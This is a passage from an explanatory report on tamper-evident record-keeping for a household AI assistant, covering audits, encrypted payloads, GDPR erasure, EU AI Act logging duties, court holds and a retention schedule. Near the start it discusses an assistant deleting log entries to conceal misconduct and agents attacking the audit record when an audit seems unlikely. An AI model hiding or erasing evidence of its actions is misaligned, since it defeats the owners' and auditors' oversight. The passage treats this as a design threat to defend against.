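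The model is theoretical, and some of its assumptions may not hold for real systems. Gans and Holden warn that a nominal sanction may not change how an agent ranks its options, and that an agent may give up nothing to conceal its actions if it uses the provider's own computers. Experimental support is still limited. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* reports that a tenfold increase in audit probability during training raised the language model's win rate against a reference by 3.9 percentage points. The researchers attribute most of this increase to deterrence, but they measured answer quality, not concealment of misconduct.

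The sanction hardly matters for the family, which doesn't train the model, but the family can decide whether the evidence survives. If the assistant had permission to delete entries, it could bring d to zero with almost no effort, and no amount of auditing could fix that. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the same incident in a different way, also finds that a credible audit is safe if the agents can't reach the record, whatever their other characteristics. It finds that partial protection helps too, because as the routes to the record narrow, agents must be more certain of an audit before attacking the record becomes worthwhile.

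### When the owner wants to erase an entry

The measures so far protect the record from the assistant, but the assistant's owner may have a stronger reason to change it. Suppose the father tells the assistant at 21:20 to leave the front door unlocked for a friend, and somebody steals a bicycle from the hall. The insurer asks for that evening's record. The father has administrator rights on the computer in the cupboard, and deleting the entry about the door could be worth several hundred euros to him.

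The same conflict arises in companies. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers an agent that checks purchase orders against invoices and reports on its own exceptions each month. The company then adds a second agent to repeat the checks from the provider's logs. The paper grades both arrangements zero for independence, since an operator with access to the host machine could rewrite those logs undetected. A second reviewer adds little when the company under review can change the records both reviewers depend on. The paper also requires a named person, never an AI system, to sign the audit.

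*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares such records to an aircraft crew's logbook. The crew may be honest, but investigators trust a flight recorder more because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator controls when anyone opens it, so the airline controls neither step. If the father set up the recorder in the house and holds all its passwords, he controls both the sealing and the opening.

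The grandmother's fingerprints can't restore a missing entry, so the family's outside copy has to be complete and in an account that the father can't close. If the grandmother owns that account and the payloads are encrypted, she can preserve the conversations without being able to read them. The copy at home is still useful because she could close the account, and anyone who wanted to erase an entry permanently would have to delete it from both copies.

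If the father holds the only decryption key, he can also block access to the encrypted record by claiming to have lost the key. Anchoring doesn't prevent this, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that access to payloads and keys needs a separate agreement. One solution is to split the master secret into three shares, one each for the mother, the father and the grandmother, so that any two can rebuild it. The father then can't block access by himself, and the grandmother needs a second share to read the family's conversations.

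This may still not satisfy the insurer, because the three are relatives and could agree to delete the entry. But the compliance lock would preserve the time of the command and the unlocking for a year, even if all three wanted to delete them, as long as the account stayed open. The family could still delete the payload containing the father's exact words, but the deletion would leave an entry with two names and a reason.

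Two recent proposals address the owner's side of the problem. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would generally require certain agents acting for users to keep real-time records of what they do (Fortune, 2026). Data & Society (2026) recommends that organisations using agents provide access to records relevant to an incident, along with independent review and clear reporting procedures. Such access is easiest to arrange before anything goes wrong. For example, if the family employs a carer who works near the microphones, they could agree in the contract that the carer receives a copy of any entry the parents use against the carer, and that nobody deletes the surrounding entries until the dispute is over.

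## Erasing a person's speech while keeping the record checkable

Suppose a friend of the mother's visits on Saturday and talks in the kitchen about a recent diagnosis. At 15:32 the assistant mistakes a word for its wake word and records eleven seconds of the conversation. On Monday the friend asks the family to delete the recording, but the family set up its recorder so that nothing could disappear unnoticed. The family can delete the friend's words and keep the record checkable if the chained entries hold only a fingerprint of the words and the words themselves are stored elsewhere.

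### The right to erasure

In the EU, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased without undue delay. The right applies, for example, when the data are no longer needed, when the person withdraws the consent that justified keeping them, or when they were collected unlawfully. There are exceptions for data needed for legal obligations, legal claims, free expression, public health, archives or research.

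The GDPR applies to append-only designs too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, states in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that technical impossibility can't justify breaking the GDPR and that designers must plan for erasure from the start. Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a chain that one party runs for itself, as this family does, but the EDPB suggests the same protective measures could be useful there.

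The family itself is probably exempt, because the GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activities. But in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exemption didn't protect a man whose home security camera also filmed the street, so it might not cover a microphone on the porch or recordings of a paid carer. It also doesn't cover the companies that supply the speech recogniser and the language model. The friend's legal claim is therefore strongest against those companies, although the parents have little reason to refuse a request that does so little harm to the record.

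In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule covers companies whose online services are aimed at children under 13, or that know they are collecting such a child's data. Parents can have the data deleted. Amendments that companies had to follow by 22 April 2026 forbid keeping the data indefinitely and require a written retention policy. To answer a child's specific request, a company may record the child's voice without a parent's prior consent, but only if it collects nothing else about the child, uses the audio for nothing else and deletes it immediately afterwards. The rule doesn't bind parents who run their own recorder, but immediate deletion is a good default for a home too.

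### Logging duties that have not started

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs that help identify, among other things, situations that may lead to a "substantial modification". *Article 3* defines this as a change that the provider's initial assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. An assistant that edits its own code could make such a change at any time.

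Article 19 requires providers, such as the companies that develop and sell these systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, those who use a high-risk system in their work.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them.

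| High-risk systems | Duties apply from | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit checks | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Products, or their safety components, under the laws in Annex I, such as those for lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026.

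Except for those meant for public authorities, high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A self-modifying product might lose this exemption by changing its own design, though it is unclear whether such a change would count.

This household will probably not be covered even after 2028. The definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the parents have no duty to keep logs for six months. The assistant is also unlikely to be high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), many smart home appliances won't be. A system that only chooses heating times to save energy isn't a safety component, but one that adjusts combustion in a gas appliance could be if its failure might cause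 a fire or carbon monoxide. It is less clear whether controlling the door lock counts, since a fault could let in a burglar. The lock would make the assistant high-risk by this route only if the law also required an outside body to assess the product's safety.

The answer could change if the parents used the assistant to monitor a carer's work, because Annex III covers some employment uses. A company that sold the assistant would also need its own assessment, since the personal-use exclusion applies only to the people who use the assistant.

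Where the six-month minimum applies, a request for erasure may still override it. Article 26 allows data protection law to provide otherwise, and the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. But the GDPR exempts data from erasure when another law requires someone to keep it, so each law refers to the other. The safest way to satisfy both is to keep the record of the event and erase the speech, because Article 12 requires logs of events and specifically requires input data only for certain biometric identification systems.

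### When a court stops deletion

In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

From 26 September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to keep saving new chats, but it still had to keep those it had already saved for the case. For about four and a half months before that, a chat that a user deleted could disappear from their account but remain in OpenAI's storage. In January 2026 the district judge upheld a separate order that OpenAI hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

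Regulators can impose similar duties. Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office can order companies it supervises to keep the data and documents the Office needs to check their compliance.

The family may also need to suspend deletion, for example while an insurer examines the stolen bicycle claim. The parents should add a hold to the record that names the entries it covers, the person who imposed it, the reason and the date for reviewing it. A hold covering only the evening of the theft wouldn't affect the friend's recording from Saturday afternoon. If a hold did cover her recording, the parents could block access to it, tell her why and delete it once the dispute was over. A hold on the whole record would be simpler to set up, but it would prevent the parents from deleting any guest's speech until the hold ended.

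### Deleting eleven seconds

The preparation for a deletion has to happen when the recorder saves the clip. Let *m* be the payload, which here contains the audio, the transcript and the guessed name of the speaker. The recorder does the following:

1. It generates a random encryption key *k* and a separate random value *r* of 32 bytes.
2. It computes the fingerprint c = H(r || m).
3. It encrypts *m* and *r* together with *k* and saves the result in the payload store.
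4. It writes *c*, the time and the microphone into an event, which joins the hash chain.
5. It puts *k* into a separate key store.

On Tuesday, after the mother and grandmother have approved the request and the waiting period has passed, the recorder adds an entry giving the authority and reason for the erasure. A small program then destroys *k* and the encrypted payload, and the recorder adds a second entry confirming this.

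The table shows the chain afterwards, with invented fingerprints and no other entries between these five.

| Entry | Text in the chain | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sat 15:30 Set a timer, payload 61d0 | 0000 | 2b9e |
| 2 | Sat 15:32 Speech without a request, payload e4a7 | 2b9e | 7f13 |
| 3 | Sat 15:41 Unlocked the front door, payload 90cc | 7f13 | a05d |
| 4 | Tue 19:05 Erase payload of entry 2. Asked by: person recorded. Approved by: mother, grandmother. Reason: private speech, no request | a05d | d8c6 |
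| 5 | Tue 19:06 Key and payload of entry 2 destroyed | d8c6 | 47f0 |

To verify entry 2, a checking program hashes 2b9e together with the entry's text. That text contains the fingerprint e4a7 but none of the friend's words, so the result is still 7f13 after those words are deleted. Entry 3 still holds 7f13 as its previous fingerprint, so the chain is unbroken. The fingerprints on the grandmother's phone remain valid for the same reason.

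The program should also check whether each payload is where the record implies it should be.

| Payload | Deletion entry | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Present and matches | None | Intact |
| Missing | Present | Erased with approval |
| Missing | None | Lost, or removed without approval |
| Present | Present | The deletion failed, or somebody restored a copy |

The deletion entry must not repeat what was erased. A reason such as "remarks about her diagnosis" would put the friend's illness into the one part of the record that nobody can change. Choosing the reason from a short standard list, with options such as "private speech" or "recorded by mistake", avoids this. The entry also uses "person recorded" instead of her name.

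Erasing a recording destroys evidence. If the friend later says that during those eleven seconds she asked the assistant to unlock the door, the family can show only that a recording existed and that two people approved its deletion.

### Fingerprints that somebody can guess

Without the random value *r*, destroying the key might not protect a short transcript from the guessing attack mentioned earlier. If the payload is a parent's "yes" or "no", an attacker needs at most two guesses. A vocabulary of 2,000 common words gives 2,000³, or 8 billion, three-word phrases. A modern graphics card can compute more than a billion hashes a second, so it can try all of them in under eight seconds.

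With *r*, the attacker would also have to guess a 32-byte number, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. This protection works only if *r* meets three conditions:

- It must be secret. If it were stored in the open beside the fingerprint, an attacker could simply add it to every guess.
- Each payload needs its own. With a shared value, two identical phrases would have the same fingerprint, and the recorder couldn't destroy the value for one payload without affecting the others.
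- It must disappear with the payload. Encrypting both with the same key ensures this.

Audio needs a random value too. Recordings are harder to guess than text because no two are identical, but with an ordinary hash, anyone who kept a copy of the clip could show that it matched the entry.

Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the payload fingerprint in the Flight Recorder only as a hash of the content, so a household that copies the design should add the random value itself.

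### Keys that somebody can compute again

The Flight Recorder derives each event's key from an epoch key, which lets an auditor open single events. But if the family deletes the key for the friend's clip, anybody with the epoch key can compute it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore warn that erasure requires destroying or re-wrapping the epoch's key material.

If the master secret survives, destroying the epoch key isn't enough either, because the same formula will produce it again from the master secret and the epoch's identifier. To erase one clip from a year's record, the family would have to take these steps:

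1. Compute and save the keys of the other 99 events in the epoch.
2. Compute and save the keys of the other 7,299 epochs.
3. Destroy the epoch key and the master secret. If the family has split the secret into three shares, at least two must go, along with any rebuilt copy.
4. Create a new master secret for future events.

Nobody can derive the destroyed keys from the saved ones. The saved keys take up only about 237 kB, but the procedure is easy to get wrong. The family would also have to repeat it whenever somebody wanted to erase an event recorded under the new master secret.

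An independent random key for each payload is simpler. A year's 730,000 keys take up about 23 MB, and the family can destroy any one of them without affecting the rest. But losing the key store would make every payload unreadable, so it needs a backup, and the backup will contain keys that the family has since destroyed. A rolling backup that overwrites itself after seven days limits how long those keys survive. The keys must never go into write-once storage, because the family could not delete them there and the payloads would stay readable.

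Even properly destroying a key doesn't guarantee permanent erasure. The EDPB points out that encrypted data may become readable if the key has leaked or somebody eventually breaks the encryption. The family should therefore also delete the encrypted payload, and rely on key destruction alone only when a lock prevents them from deleting a copy.

### Copies outside the record

By Tuesday, the friend's words may have spread well beyond the payload store.

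| Place | What may remain | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's database | The transcript | Delete it there too |
| Working memory | "She is ill, so suggest a quiet evening" | Follow links from the recording to notes based on it |
| Daily summary | A sentence about the visit | Write the summary again without that source |
| Code repository | Her sentence, saved as a test case | Rewrite the repository's history |
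| Model provider | The text of the call | Ask the provider to delete it |
| Trained weights | An influence on the model's output | Retrain without the recording |

Searching working memory for her exact words won't find the note about a quiet evening, so each note and summary must list the identifiers of the payloads it came from. A summary of several notes must list the identifiers from all of them. The assistant may have to rewrite a daily summary from the remaining 299 exchanges. If some of those payloads have already expired, a parent can edit the summary by hand.

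Restoring a backup can undo a deletion. If the computer fails on Wednesday and a parent restores Sunday's backup, the note about the friend's illness will return. The family should check every restored backup against the deletion entries in the record and repeat any deletions it undid before the assistant starts.

An assistant that modifies itself can also copy speech into its code repository. Suppose it adjusts its wake-word detector on Sunday and saves the friend's sentence as a test. Removing the sentence from Sunday's version in Git would change the identifiers of that version and every later one, so the code versions listed in the record would no longer match the repository. The test should therefore hold only the payload's identifier and fetch the text when it runs. Once the payload is deleted, the launcher can skip the test.

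The family can't delete the provider's copy, and a court order like the one against OpenAI may prevent the provider from deleting it. The deletion entry should record that the parents have asked the provider to delete its copy, and a later entry can record the provider's reply.

Model weights are the hardest case, because destroying the key to a recording doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. The most reliable remedy is to go back to a version from before that training and retrain it without the recording, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Other methods of removing the influence of particular data need less computation, but it is difficult to prove that they have worked. The EDPB concluded in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data can't automatically be considered anonymous. The family should choose a provider that doesn't train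 on its conversations. If the assistant ever trains a model of its own, it should use only text that the people recorded have agreed to.

### Whether the remaining fingerprint is personal data

The EDPB considers the fingerprint e4a7 personal data while the secret random value exists, even though nobody can read the friend's words from it. Once that value is gone, the EDPB says, the fingerprint should no longer be linkable to the original, provided that the value hasn't leaked and the hash function remains secure.

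The EDPB is more confident about "perfectly hiding" commitments, which are fingerprints that reveal nothing about the original, even to somebody with unlimited computing power. It considers such a fingerprint useless once the original and its secret are deleted. The household's fingerprint doesn't quite meet that standard because it depends on the strength of an ordinary hash function.

The EDPB nevertheless advises against storing encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain, because data there is often difficult to erase. The household's design mostly avoids this problem because, if the family anchors its record publicly, it publishes only a combined fingerprint for each batch of entries and keeps the individual fingerprints at home.

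The answer may also depend on who holds the data. Under a separate draft from July, the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). For example, the parents could connect a combined fingerprint to their own entries even if it would be meaningless to a stranger. The final version may differ, since the draft was open for public consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

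In practice, the rest of entry 2 reveals more than its fingerprint does. It shows that somebody spoke in the kitchen at 15:32 on Saturday, and the parents know who was visiting. The speaker's guessed name therefore belongs in the payload, where it disappears with the speech. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily somebody could link the remaining metadata to a person. For this household, an entry that reveals only the time of a conversation seems acceptable to keep if it also has an expiry date.

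### A sample retention schedule

These periods are a starting point for this household, not legal requirements.

| Material | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audio from a child's ordinary request | Until the assistant has answered | The transcript is enough when little is at stake |
| Other audio that led to no important action | 1 day | Somebody may notice a mistake or object |
| Audio behind an unlocking, purchase or message | 90 days | Most disputes should have come up by then |
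| Transcripts and the text the model received | 30 days | Faults may take weeks to notice |
| The model's reasoning | 14 days | It may contain guesses about people |
| Details of orders, approvals and refusals | 1 year | The parents can compare the same season in two years |
| Events and fingerprints, including deletions | 1 year | They contain no speech and show whether anything is missing |
| Code versions and rules | As long as any event refers to them | Nobody could interpret the events without them |
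| Notes based on speech | As long as their source, unless the person agrees to more | Otherwise a note would outlive the deleted speech |
| Backups of the key store | 7 days | A destroyed key survives no longer than this |

A hold suspends these periods for the entries it covers, and a request like the friend's shortens them. The family should tell her that the recording became unreadable in the house on Tuesday, that the last backup of its key will be gone a week later, and that this does not cover the provider's copy.

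For routine expiry, one deletion entry a day can list the payloads that expired and the rule that applied, so each clip doesn't need its own entry.

The events themselves also expire after a year, which removes the beginning of the chain. Before deleting January's events, the recorder should save the last January fingerprint and the number of entries so far. February's first entry contains the same fingerprint, so a checking program can start there. The grandmother's message from the end of January can confirm that this starting point is genuine.
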